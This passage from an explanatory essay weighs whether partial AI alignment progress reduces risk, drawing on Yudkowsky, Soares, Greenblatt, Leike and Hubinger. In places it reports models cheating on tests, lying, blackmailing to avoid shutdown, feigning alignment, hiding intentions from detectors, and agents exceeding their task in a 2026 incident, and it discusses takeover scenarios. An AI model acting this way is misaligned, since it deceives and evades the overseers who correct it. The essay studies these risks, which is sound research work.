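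If the solver knew how hard the problem was, she would do best to spend a fixed amount of effort on each approach and then abandon it for good. Since she doesn't know, she should sometimes return to an earlier approach. In Wu's example, when she leaves her first approach, she thinks it is 41 per cent likely to be sound and the problem is 60 per cent likely to be hard. After she has worked just as long on a second approach without success, those figures rise to 43 and 69 per cent. The first approach now seems more likely to be sound because a hard problem would explain why it hasn't worked yet. She then works on both approaches for a while before starting a third.

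Wu also shows that if hard problems are solvable but slow to solve, the solver should never stop looking for new approaches, even if she would not have started had she known the problem was hard. After failing for long enough, she becomes convinced that all her approaches were flawed, and failure with a flawed approach is no evidence about the problem. If hard problems are instead impossible, she should stop after a limited number of approaches. The model is much simpler than any research field, but it gives a reason not to treat a list of failed alignment agendas as strong evidence that alignment is unachievable.

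The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion in a passage that *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes. He wrote that people can usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem or prove it impossible within ten years, and that early failures reveal little about its difficulty unless they lead to such a proof. If the clean versions of alignment were impossible, he expected a messier problem that would need more concerted effort but would mostly be a long list of fairly easy tasks. Such a list would make the amount of work more predictable, but it would support the graded conception only if finishing some of the tasks were useful without the others. If safety needed all of them, alignment would be like the railway, because the work would be predictable but would have no value until it was complete.

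### The logistic success curve

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much less hopeful about what extra effort can do for a project in serious trouble. He explained why in MIRI's 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. In it, a character called Amber has invested in a company that plans to build drones that buy and sell goods in poor countries. She worries that people will trick the drones into giving money away, but the company's head, Mr Topaz, does not. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to advise him, and argues that raising the chance of a secure product from 0 to 10 per cent would be very valuable.

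Coral replies that advice multiplies the odds of success and can't simply add 10 percentage points. If the odds against the project are 1,000,000 to 1, and very tactful advice makes success five times as likely, they become 200,000 to 1. The chance of success goes from 0.0001 to 0.0005 per cent, which still rounds to 0.0 per cent. Coral adds that if a project had a 15 per cent chance, it could make sense to look for ways to raise that to 30 or 80 per cent.

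The same fivefold improvement in the odds has very different effects at different starting points:

| Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 15% | 47% | 32 |
| 80% | 95% | 15 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.8 |

If L is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, the chance of success is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)). Plotting p against L gives the logistic success curve, which is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. A small increase in L raises p by about p(1 − p) times the size of the increase, so the same increase raises p most when success and failure are equally likely.

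Yudkowsky presents the curve as a common pattern and gives no data for it, but it follows from a simple version of the threshold conception. Suppose a system is safe if the quality of the work on it exceeds some level T. Developers aim for quality m and miss by a random amount that follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat fatter tails than the normal curve. The log odds of success are then (m − T)/s, where s measures how large the misses tend to be. Each unit of planned quality adds the same amount to the log odds, however far m is from T, but it raises the probability of success noticeably only when m is near T.

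### Should progress be counted in log odds?

By 2022 Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that humanity would survive the arrival of highly capable AI. He proposed on April Fools' Day, but mostly in earnest, that people working on the problem try to raise the log odds of survival, and called this dying with dignity. A reply from the same year, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, explains that Yudkowsky wanted to keep people motivated. Doubling a tiny chance of survival still leaves it at about 0 per cent, but raises the log odds about as much as any other doubling of the odds.

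He also wanted to stop people from deceiving themselves. In the 2017 dialogue, Amber considers assuming that Coral is wrong about everything, because she can win only if Coral is wrong. Coral warns that people who reason this way tend to do it repeatedly, until they are planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. If five independent assumptions each have a 1 in 10 chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 1 in 100,000. Someone who measures progress in log odds can record it without making any such assumptions.

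Log odds can also help people with very different forecasts compare agendas. Suppose one researcher gives humanity a 1 per cent chance and another gives it 80 per cent, and they agree that some result would double the odds. The first should raise her estimate to about 2 per cent and the second to about 89 per cent. The second gain is about nine times larger in percentage points, but the two are equal in log odds, which reflects the researchers' agreement about how much the result helps.

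However, maximising average log odds can conflict with maximising the expected chance of survival. Suppose plan A has an equal chance of leaving humanity with a 0.1 per cent or a 9.9 per cent chance of survival, while plan B leaves it with 3 per cent for certain. Plan A is better, because its overall chance of survival is 5 per cent. But its average log odds correspond to a chance of only about 1 per cent, so a person who maximised average log odds would choose plan B. When survival is likely, the same person would make the opposite error, preferring an even gamble between 90.1 and 99.9 per cent, which averages 95, to a guaranteed 97 per cent.

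Such a person might even refuse free information. If she puts the chance of survival at 5 per cent, and a study would reveal whether it is really 0.1 or 9.9 per cent, agreeing to read the study lowers her average log odds.

Log odds can still be a useful rule of thumb for valuing one step in a long series. Starting from odds of 1 to 1,000,000, nine improvements that each multiply the odds by five raise the chance of success to about 66 per cent. The ninth adds 38 percentage points and the first adds almost nothing, but the ninth's effect depends on the other eight. Equal credit for each seems fair, and the Shapley value would assign it. This defence works only if the other improvements are likely to come. If only three ever do, the final chance is about 0.01 per cent. Anyone who confidently expects all nine should already put the chance of success near 66 per cent, not 1 in a million.

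"Playing to your outs" is a phrase from card games such as *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly works out which unlikely cards, her outs, would still let her win, and plays as if one of them were coming. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* presents this as Yudkowsky's strategy under a more encouraging name. Playing to your outs does not mean betting everything on one clever scheme. Someone who sees no outs should look for some, for example new alignment strategies or ways to gain time.

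Commenters on the post objected that nobody knows all of humanity's outs the way a card player knows her deck. Someone who overlooks most of them might take a reckless gamble because it seems to be the only hope, and so ruin better chances. One commenter added that if an out is that things are less bad than they seem, a sensible all-round plan will usually do better than a desperate one.

A more careful version of this idea uses expected value. Suppose a researcher is 90 per cent sure that the chance of success is 1 in a million, and 10 per cent sure that it is 15 per cent. Multiplying the odds of success by five would raise her overall probability of success by about 3.2 percentage points, nearly all of it from the possibility that her main view is wrong. She can choose work that would help in that case, as long as she still treats it as 10 per cent likely rather than certain.

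### How sure can a pessimist be?

Cotton-Barratt's box and Yudkowsky's logistic curve lead to different conclusions, but both can describe how the chance of success rises with effort. When effort is plotted on a logarithmic scale, the box gives a straight line between x and y, and the curve gives an S. In practice, they differ in how confident one can be that the problem lies far along the flat part of the S, where doubling the effort adds almost nothing to the chance of success.

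Suppose two people agree that a problem has an even chance of needing more than 100 times the effort spent so far, and both spread their beliefs along a logistic curve. The first is 80 per cent confident that D, the total effort needed, lies within a range whose top is 81 times its bottom. The second is equally confident of a range whose top is only about 4 times its bottom. The first should give the next doubling of effort about a 1 in 100 chance of success, and the second about 1 in 140,000. To justify odds of a million to one, a person must therefore know fairly precisely how hard the problem is, as railway builders do and Fermat did not, as well as think it very hard.

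*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* (Kwa, 2022) offers a rule of thumb for testing such confidence. It starts from a typical problem that people have a 10 per cent chance of solving if they double the resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, or 1,000 times the resources, to reach the same 10 per cent. Kwa thinks that most problems that are soluble in theory are easier than that, and gives starting a Mars colony and solving the Riemann hypothesis as examples. A problem ten times more tractable than the typical one would almost certainly be solved with a single doubling, but such problems are rarely both important and neglected. Most problems therefore have between a 1 per cent and a 100 per cent chance of being solved with the next doubling.

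Cotton-Barratt's formula also gives a narrow range. It sets tractability at p / log(y/z), where z is the effort so far and y is the effort needed in the worst case. If success by y is certain, tractability falls only from 0.43 to 0.07 as y rises from 10 times z to a million times z. The drone project is far below both ranges. If doubling its resources doubled its odds, the next doubling would add a 1 in a million chance of success, 10,000 times less than the bottom of Kwa's range.

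But Kwa allows for exceptions, and the drone project is probably one. A problem can be much less tractable if returns are far from logarithmic, if it has no solution, or if nobody has a plan of attack. The mathematician Richard Hamming said his colleagues at Bell Labs didn't work on time travel, teleportation or antigravity for this last reason. Mr Topaz has no plan of attack because he doesn't believe there is a problem. Coral thinks secure drones would need a different project under a different leader, so the hopeless odds apply to this company rather than to the task. It is easier to justify million-to-one odds against a single alignment agenda than against the whole field, since an outsider may be able to see that the agenda doesn't address the hard part of its problem.

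One commenter on Kwa's post pointed out that MIRI makes a similar claim about the whole field, because it sees no promising approach to the core of the alignment problem. Another estimated that 20 researchers working half-time for five years had already spent 100,000 hours on technical alignment without agreeing on a solution. Commenters then discussed a school student who has worked on a problem for 100 hours and failed. Some argued that she still has more than a 1 per cent chance of solving it in the next 100 hours, unless she has strong evidence that it is hard, such as the mathematician John Conway's failure to solve it. Others answered that she may have run out of methods by then. That seems less likely for a whole research field, which can learn and invent new ones.

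Logarithmic returns are a starting assumption for people who know little about a problem, and good evidence can override it. Another comment on Kwa's post uses the example of a COVID vaccine. When the disease appeared, everyone could see that raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would achieve nothing, because neither amount could pay for delivering doses to billions of people. A pessimist about alignment needs a similar reason, based on the structure of the problem. Yudkowsky believes he has several, and his argument has to rest on them because past failures are not strong enough evidence.

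Many researchers do not claim to know the difficulty so precisely. Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, drew a graph of the range of views, from alignment being trivial to its being as hard as the P versus NP problem in theoretical computer science, with building the steam engine and the Apollo programme in between. Hubinger (2025) writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that little evidence so far rules out an Apollo-sized problem, and is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP. *How hard a problem is alignment* tries to turn these labels into amounts of work, which a funder would need before using Cotton-Barratt's box.

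Low difficulty alone doesn't guarantee success, since people must also do the work in time. Hubinger expects them to succeed if the problem is only as hard as building the steam engine. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues instead that even then the world is likely to fail unless governments and AI developers take the risk of extinction more seriously.

A funder torn between these views can give each some weight. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that alignment is hopelessly out of reach, and gives the other 10 per cent to the box in which the next doubling has a 15 per cent chance. Overall, the doubling has a 1.5 per cent chance, which is low but still inside Kwa's range. For that chance to fall to 1 in a million, she would have to give the box a probability of only 1 in 150,000.

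## Why do some researchers think partial alignment is worth little?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, expect a superintelligence that is only partly or mostly aligned to be catastrophic. Yudkowsky doesn't think an AI system must share human values exactly to be worth anything, though his pessimism can sound that way. In the online resources for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares answer no to the question *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* They think that people who really understood what they were doing could build an AI with some tolerance for error.

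### How much alignment would be enough?

Yudkowsky states his standard in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. He would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, and adds that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and writes that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

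Yudkowsky also thinks the AI must be powerful enough to perform a "pivotal act", a single task that would stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He points out that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one does nothing to stop a careless competitor. He therefore holds a threshold conception of success that requires extreme capability but only slightly better than even odds on that one task.

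He thinks reaching that threshold is nearly all the work. Once developers can make an AI less than certain to kill everyone, he expects them to get the risk below 5 per cent with slightly more effort. This fits the logistic success curve. If the chance of survival starts at 1 in a million, reaching 50 per cent multiplies the odds by a million, while going from 50 to 95 per cent multiplies them by only 19.

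Yudkowsky and Soares argue in another of the book's resources, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, that a mostly aligned AI wouldn't necessarily bring about a mostly good future. They say alignment doesn't vary along a single scale, so an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time isn't necessarily 95 per cent nice. To show how one missing value can spoil the outcome, they imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and so might find the best possible day and repeat it forever. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers skilled enough to get that close could also stop the AI from acting before they had finished.

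A more modest hope is that an AI with millions of preferences would have a small one for people getting what they want, and would spend a millionth of the universe's resources on it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that few of the ways an AI could care a little about people would turn out well. The AI might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. Or it might preserve people but edit them to suit its other preferences, much as people might edit parasites out of nature.

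Others are less sure that a takeover would be so deadly. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* treats the number of deaths as guesswork, and as depending partly on whether killing many people would help the AIs gain or keep power. If people might survive some takeovers, AIs that cared even slightly about them could save many lives, so partial alignment would have some value even after a loss of control.

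Yudkowsky and Soares care less about whether an AI starts with exactly the right values than about whether it would let people correct their mistakes. If it would, many of those mistakes would be survivable. But they expect an AI's willingness to accept correction to be hard to preserve as AI becomes more capable.

### Does the first attempt have to work?

Engineers usually learn from their failures. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that alignment researchers can't do this once an AI is able to kill everyone, because nobody would survive to correct the mistake. Their methods therefore have to work on the "first critical try", and what they learn from weak systems may not make a strong one reliable.

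Some researchers doubt the value of partial alignment mainly because a weak AI never has a real chance to take over. A commenter on *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes an example from the book's resources, in which you consider making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country. You could first make him the mock dictator of your town. But Bob would know that the townspeople could still beat him up, so you would learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to convince a weak AI that it had a real chance to take over. But they would need a theory of how AI minds work to know whether the test resembled the real situation, and they couldn't test that theory in advance.

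Some problems may also appear only in very capable systems, such as an AI deliberately acting more aligned than it is. Yudkowsky guesses that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would first arise after AI systems had begun to deceive their makers in this way.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, denies that there is only one try at alignment. Transformer quotes his view that people can fail many times and learn from it, because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. A new model needs a lot of capital and improves fairly slowly during training, and progress has been very smooth so far. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he adds that developers can use each aligned model to help supervise the next one.

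Extra tries would help a lot. If a method has a 70 per cent chance of working, three independent tries give a 97 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

The non-review makes a similar reply to the example of Bob. It argues that there will be many Bobs, who start as interns and later manage teams, and one may become the real mayor of a town before anyone considers him for dictator. To take everyone by surprise, they would all have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. The non-review considers this very unlikely and expects failures of growing size along the way. The hacking incident of 2026, in which AI agents knowingly went beyond their task, was a visible and survivable failure of this kind.

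Yudkowsky and Soares answer that their argument doesn't depend on the speed of progress. Even if progress is gradual, at some point AI systems go from being unable to take over to being able to, and a system aiming to take over would have reason to behave well until then.

Smooth progress across model generations helps only to the extent that people can see alignment failures. Suppose the first model able to take over is ten generations away, and alignment methods have an independent 10 per cent chance of failing in each generation. If people notice and repair every failure before the last generation, only the last one matters, and the chance of success is 90 per cent. If every failure stays hidden and carries over to later models, perhaps because misaligned models help to build their successors, the chance of success falls to about 35 per cent.

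Garriga-Alonso admits that the biggest objection to his view is that AI systems may have behaved well only because they couldn't yet take over. He replies that the models he had seen also couldn't hide a plot in the reasoning they wrote out before answering, and that no takeover plot had ever appeared there. This is evidence about those models, but it will be weaker evidence about later ones if they become better at concealment.

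### How much damage can a small error do?

An AI with a slightly wrong goal may do little harm while it is weak, because it can't reach the situations where its goal conflicts with what people want. A powerful AI can choose among far more options, and will pick whichever one its goal scores highest, even if that score is a mistake. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Halving the errors in an AI's goal therefore might not halve the damage. Mathematical work on how the errors relate to the damage has reached very different answers, depending on its assumptions.

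Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a robot whose goal includes some of the things a person values but not all. In one example, the designer of a system that recommends online content cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The system's goal includes only the first two. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four quantities can't add up to more than 100. If none of them can fall below zero, the system might take this path:

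| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Full optimisation | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

Pursuing the incomplete goal helps at first, then leaves people worse off than before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that omitting even one valued quantity can make the loss arbitrarily large. The proof requires that the omitted quantity can fall low enough, that no quantity can rise or fall without limit while total value stays above a given level, and that the goal stays fixed. If the person can update the goal at regular intervals, the robot can produce lasting benefits even under pessimistic assumptions about its behaviour. In the example, a designer who added diversity and well-being to the goal at the best point could keep all 20 units.

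A fixed goal can be right about almost every outcome and still lead an AI to choose a disastrous one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction, which gives it four possible settings. It values three of them exactly as people do but gives its highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash, so if it simply maximises its score, it will choose the crash. With twenty switches there are about a million settings, and a test could rule out this kind of error only by allowing fewer than one wrong value in a million. If the possible states of the world form a continuum, no test with any tolerance for error is strict enough, because a goal can be right almost everywhere and still give its highest score to a tiny region around the worst possible state.

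These theorems show that a catastrophic goal could pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues themselves consider the spike an unnatural goal. They also study what happens as the AI's power to optimise grows without limit, which real systems may never approach. And the more states people consider perfect, the more states an AI's goal can be wrong about before optimising it is certain to lead to the worst one. If people consider 100 of 1,000 possible states perfect, the goal must be wrong about at least 101.

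An AI could also care about everything people care about, but in the wrong proportions. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant AI that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but might sacrifice all satisfaction to serve more meals. The possible damage depends on the trade-offs available. Such an AI always ends up in a state where it can't improve one thing people care about without making another worse. If people would find every state of that kind acceptable, the wrong proportions can't cause a catastrophe.

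The size of the rare, extreme errors also matters. Suppose an AI's score for each option is the option's true value plus an independent random error. If value and error follow the same normal distribution centred on zero, then on average half of any score, however high, is true value, so choosing options with higher scores keeps helping. But if huge errors are much more common than huge values, the highest scores consist almost entirely of error, and the options that get them are on average no better than the rest. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines this difference for models trained on human feedback and finds that such heavy-tailed errors can ruin the result, while less extreme errors can still allow good outcomes.

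Researchers disagree about which case is typical. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that training never produces exactly the intended goal, and that strong optimisation would plausibly turn the difference into serious harm by default. Since nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, they want a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for policy gradient, a common training method that makes a model's higher-scoring outputs more likely. Such training can stall for a long time on mediocre outputs, and some errors in the scores are harmless or even helpful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise concludes that stronger optimisation doesn't make every imperfect measure harmful, since the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

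Developers could also build AI that optimises less. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, which choose at random from, say, the best-scoring 1 per cent of options. If the AI in the railway with twenty switches mistakenly gave one crash the highest score, a maximiser would choose that crash every time, while a quantilizer would choose it about once in 10,000 decisions. The mathematics therefore supports Yudkowsky most strongly for an AI that optimises very hard for a goal nobody can change.

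### Can developers add robustness later?

In MIRI's dialogue about the drone company, Amber also asks why the company can't add security to a finished product, as one might add a password to an operating system. Coral, the security expert, answers that developers must make robust everything an attacker can reach and everything those parts interact with, and that they have to plan for this from the beginning. She expects a secure version of a new product to take at least two years longer or 50 per cent longer, whichever is less.

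The argument applies when something is searching for flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that ordinary users are equally likely to meet, and developers fix 950 of them. Ordinary users will run into trouble 95 per cent less often, a large graded benefit. But an attacker needs only one flaw and still has 50 to choose from. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be more like the attacker.

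Coral accepts that developers can often fix bugs as they appear, as long as a failure wouldn't destroy anything important. She says that for such software, this is probably a better use of limited resources than trying to prevent every flaw in advance.

*AGI Ruin* raises a similar worry about tools that detect an AI's bad intentions. Training an AI until the detector stops raising alarms partly makes its thoughts more aligned and partly makes its bad thoughts harder to detect. Garriga-Alonso cites a more encouraging experiment, in which Cundy and Gleave trained a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity. The share of lies fell from 25 to 5 per cent, even though they never updated the detector to keep up with the model. That is a large improvement if people can survive the system's lies, but the remaining 5 per cent could still be fatal if the system were able to take over.

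*Success without dignity* replies more generally that humanity might avoid catastrophe through luck, without the careful engineering that Coral demands. It places the burden of proof on people who say otherwise. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims that failure is certain, but it gives a funder little help in estimating how likely such luck is to be enough, or which research would make that more likely.

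### Are researchers working on the wrong problem?

Soares thinks that much alignment research produces knowledge about the wrong things. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to a very wide range of new tasks, but its alignment will not. He calls this the sharp left turn. He compares it to human evolution, which selected people for having descendants, but they became clever enough to invent birth control.

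In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares asks how several proposals would survive that turn. Some researchers want to train AI to be truthful, so that people can ask it whether it is plotting against them. Soares replies that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable AI directed at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamonds, and that truth is much harder to specify. Others would train a second system to report what the first one knows. He expects the first system to develop concepts that the second can't interpret when the reports matter most. A third proposal would start by making image classifiers ask for guidance in ambiguous cases. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the essay, compares this to working on a safe elevator when the task is to build a safe bridge.

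If Soares is right, such projects could all meet their own goals without bringing anyone closer to aligning a superintelligence. Yudkowsky is harsher and writes in *AGI Ruin* that another billion dollars for the field would mostly produce noise.

But Soares doesn't hold the binary conception. He supports work on interpretability, which he thinks would put people in a better position even if it fell short of its highest aims. He also says success in John Wentworth's research on natural abstractions would solve "a big chunk of the problem". Wentworth suspects that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so people could learn to recognise an AI's concepts even if its mind were very different from theirs. Soares doubts Wentworth's main hypothesis but approves of the attempt because it addresses what he considers the central difficulty.

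He even calls that difficulty "normally hard", and blames the poor prospects on how few people are working on it. If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated agendas of this kind, he would start to think the odds were favourable. For example, if each agenda independently had a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 87 per cent with a hundred agendas and 6 per cent with three.

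Shimi (2022), in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, agrees that no current proposal is good enough to bet on, yet thinks the field is making progress. Science often advances through ideas that are wrong or incomplete. Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun at first predicted observations less well than its predecessor, and chemists worked out the formulas of molecules by combining several approaches that were each partly right. Shimi takes the phrase "productive mistakes" from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who described his friend Yutaka Taniyama as having a gift for making mistakes in the right direction. The two formulated a conjecture that Andrew Wiles later proved on the way to Fermat's last theorem. Even when success on a problem seems entirely binary, some people's unfinished work can allow others to solve it.

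Shimi judges alignment agendas the same way. For instance, he doubts Wentworth's hypothesis is true but thinks the work has already improved how researchers think about human values. According to *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, the researcher Richard Ngo also holds that science progresses by developing new concepts, and adds that people worried about AI often treated abstract arguments as more decisive than they were. That criticism could apply to Soares's confidence about which difficulty is central.

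The historical examples are selective, since people remember productive mistakes and forget most of the others. Shimi expects most new ideas to be worthless, and we can't tell from the history which ones will help. Time is also a problem, because Shimi thinks the field has 5 to 15 years and admits that science has usually taken much longer to solve problems like this. He wants to find ways to speed it up. Soares thinks even the research he likes best would need about a century at the previous decade's pace. They agree that wrong proposals can contribute to a solution, but Shimi is more hopeful that people can learn from them quickly enough.

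### Which systems do the arguments apply to?

If the arguments are sound, AI systems that people can no longer correct must meet a high threshold of alignment. Even Yudkowsky's modest standard of safety is hard to reach because of how much people must understand. Making such a system somewhat better aligned would do little good if it still fell below the threshold.

The arguments are much weaker for systems that people can still correct. Developers can change those systems' goals, fix their flaws and try again after a failure. An unfinished research agenda can make such systems safer, or keep a more capable system correctable for longer. It can also show that a system is too dangerous to use, although Yudkowsky expects a careless competitor would then build something similar within two years.

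A funder who finds these arguments convincing may therefore still have reason to support partial progress. In the earlier choice between a broad experimental programme and an attempt to prove one theorem, she should prefer the theorem only if she is more than 75 per cent sure that partial progress is worthless. If partial progress is worthless only for systems that people cannot correct, she would have to be more than 75 per cent sure that the systems that matter will be impossible to correct.

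## When does each improvement lower the risk?

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks the danger from misaligned AI depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five levels of effort and estimates the chance of AI takeover under each.

| Plan | Who makes the effort | What the safety work gets |
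|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years, with slower AI development |
| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company | Its lead of two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company that takes little interest | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

He puts the risk at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. He thinks people should mainly work on making Plans C and D go better, which depends heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

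These figures are Greenblatt's own judgements. He was the second most accurate of 413 entrants in a 2025 AI forecasting contest, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, but such a contest can't test forecasts of a takeover. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project forecasts how AI will develop, has a similar view. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the current path won't allow enough. The two have worked together on a proposal for an international slowdown, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

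A risk that falls from 75 to 7 per cent as effort rises is consistent with both the graded and the binary conception. Suppose safety depends on a single discovery, which people have a 25 per cent chance of making in time under Plan E and a 93 per cent chance under Plan A. The risks would then match Greenblatt's, even though unfinished work would have no value. The plans also differ in how fast AI develops and how well governments cooperate, so much of the 68-point gap may have little to do with alignment research. Testing the graded conception requires looking at what individual improvements achieve.

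### What has training achieved so far?

The most visible improvements come from training current models to behave well. Developers look for a bad behaviour, add training that discourages it, and test the model again. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, describes the results in *Alignment is not solved* (2026).

Anthropic's main test is automated auditing. An AI auditor receives a scenario to investigate, for example that the model under test is a shopping assistant on the dark web, or that it will soon be shut down unless people come to harm. The auditor tries to make the model misbehave, and a separate AI system scores the transcript. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best available.

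Leike was nervous early in 2025. Developers had begun to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, and some of the models they trained this way cheated on programming tests or lied. Most would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. But the audit results improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, did much better than the models it had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

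Leike's clearest example is agentic misalignment, in which a model working on its own takes harmful steps, such as blackmail, to protect itself or its goals. Anthropic added some example answers and practice tasks, as well as some artificial data for the system that assigns rewards. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the rate of agentic misalignment in its tests was "essentially 0".

The graded conception describes this kind of progress. If a model stops blackmailing people, its users are better off even if it still has other faults, and this doesn't require a finished theory of alignment. However, Leike notes that equally simple training could make a model malicious, so the next developer could easily undo the gain.

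Progress was also uneven. Anthropic spent much of 2025 looking for ways to supervise models on hard tasks that have no clear right answer, and Leike says it made little headway. The improvement came mostly where people could easily tell good behaviour from bad.

Good results can also lower estimates of risk even when no research has reduced the risk. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. For the new estimate he assumed that alignment would make no further progress, but he had found current models more aligned than he expected. This may be partly because models learn a good deal about human values from the text they are trained to predict, which developers use mainly to make models capable. If so, his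 estimate fell partly because the problem turned out to be easier than it looked, and a funder shouldn't credit the whole fall to alignment agendas.

### What does "10 per cent done" mean?

Chris Olah places the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP on a scale of difficulty, but doesn't say how much work each one has taken. A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong gives rough estimates, most of which its author got by asking AI models.

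| Project | Person-years of work |
|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme | about 3.5 million |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000 to 6,000 |
| AI safety, so far | 3,600 to 27,000 |

P versus NP is near the hard end of Olah's scale, even though mathematicians have put less work into it than engineers put into steam-engine safety. It is hard because it needs a new idea, which more people and money may not produce.

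The essay suggests that alignment is probably more work than steam-engine safety and less than Apollo, and that the field may be 10 to 20 per cent done. If the work so far amounts to about 10,000 person-years, the middle of the range, the whole job would take 50,000 to 100,000. The 10 per cent figure is based mainly on progress in the previous five years.

The essay also gives a reason to expect gradual benefits. In most fields, people add precautions one at a time, study how each can fail, and patch the gaps until the result is safe enough. The author expects AI safety to resemble nuclear or air safety more than cryptography, where success may depend on one very hard discovery. But even air safety needed a science of aerodynamics, and the author can't rule out that alignment needs some equally basic theory that nobody has developed yet.

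A field that is 10 per cent done may have secured much more or much less than 10 per cent of the value. Suppose the work consists of ten precautions that take equal effort. The first removes half of the original risk if each precaution halves the remaining risk, but it removes none if safety requires all ten. If nine of them deal with systems like today's and the tenth deals with superhuman systems, which carry most of the danger, then most of the danger could remain when the work is 90 per cent done.

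The historical examples differ in the same way. By about 1870, engineers had put some 3,600 person-years into steam-engine safety, which was between 12 and 25 per cent of the eventual total. Boilers already had safety valves by then, and inspectors had been checking them for about a decade. In rocketry, by contrast, nobody had reached the Moon after the first 10 per cent of the work.

The value of the work also depends on when dangerous systems arrive. The essay assumes they will arrive in 5 to 20 years, says the field is not on track to finish in time, and calls for its growth rate to more than double.

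### Does a better score mean a lower risk?

Leike and his colleague Evan Hubinger think the hardest part of the problem is still ahead. Today people can read what a model has done and judge whether it was acceptable. Leike expects that once models act in ways people can't understand, improving an audit score will be like optimising a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

Hubinger's essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* helps show how much of the danger the recent successes address. In early 2024 he listed three ways training might produce a dangerously misaligned model and estimated the probability that each would become a catastrophic problem.

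| Possible cause | Chance he gave in 2024 | What he thought two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict huge amounts of text | 5–10% | Less likely, now 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | It has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Much reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and developers have barely met it |

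Tasks of the last kind could reward a model for acquiring money and influence, and such a model might then pretend to be aligned to keep its goals. If we take the middle of each range and treat the three causes as independent, the chance that at least one proves catastrophic was about 37 per cent in 2024. The good news about text prediction lowers that chance only to about 34 per cent. Removing agentic misalignment helps with the middle row, but Hubinger regards it as the easy version of the problem because the models wrote their bad intentions where people could read them. He expects more capable models to hide such intentions better.

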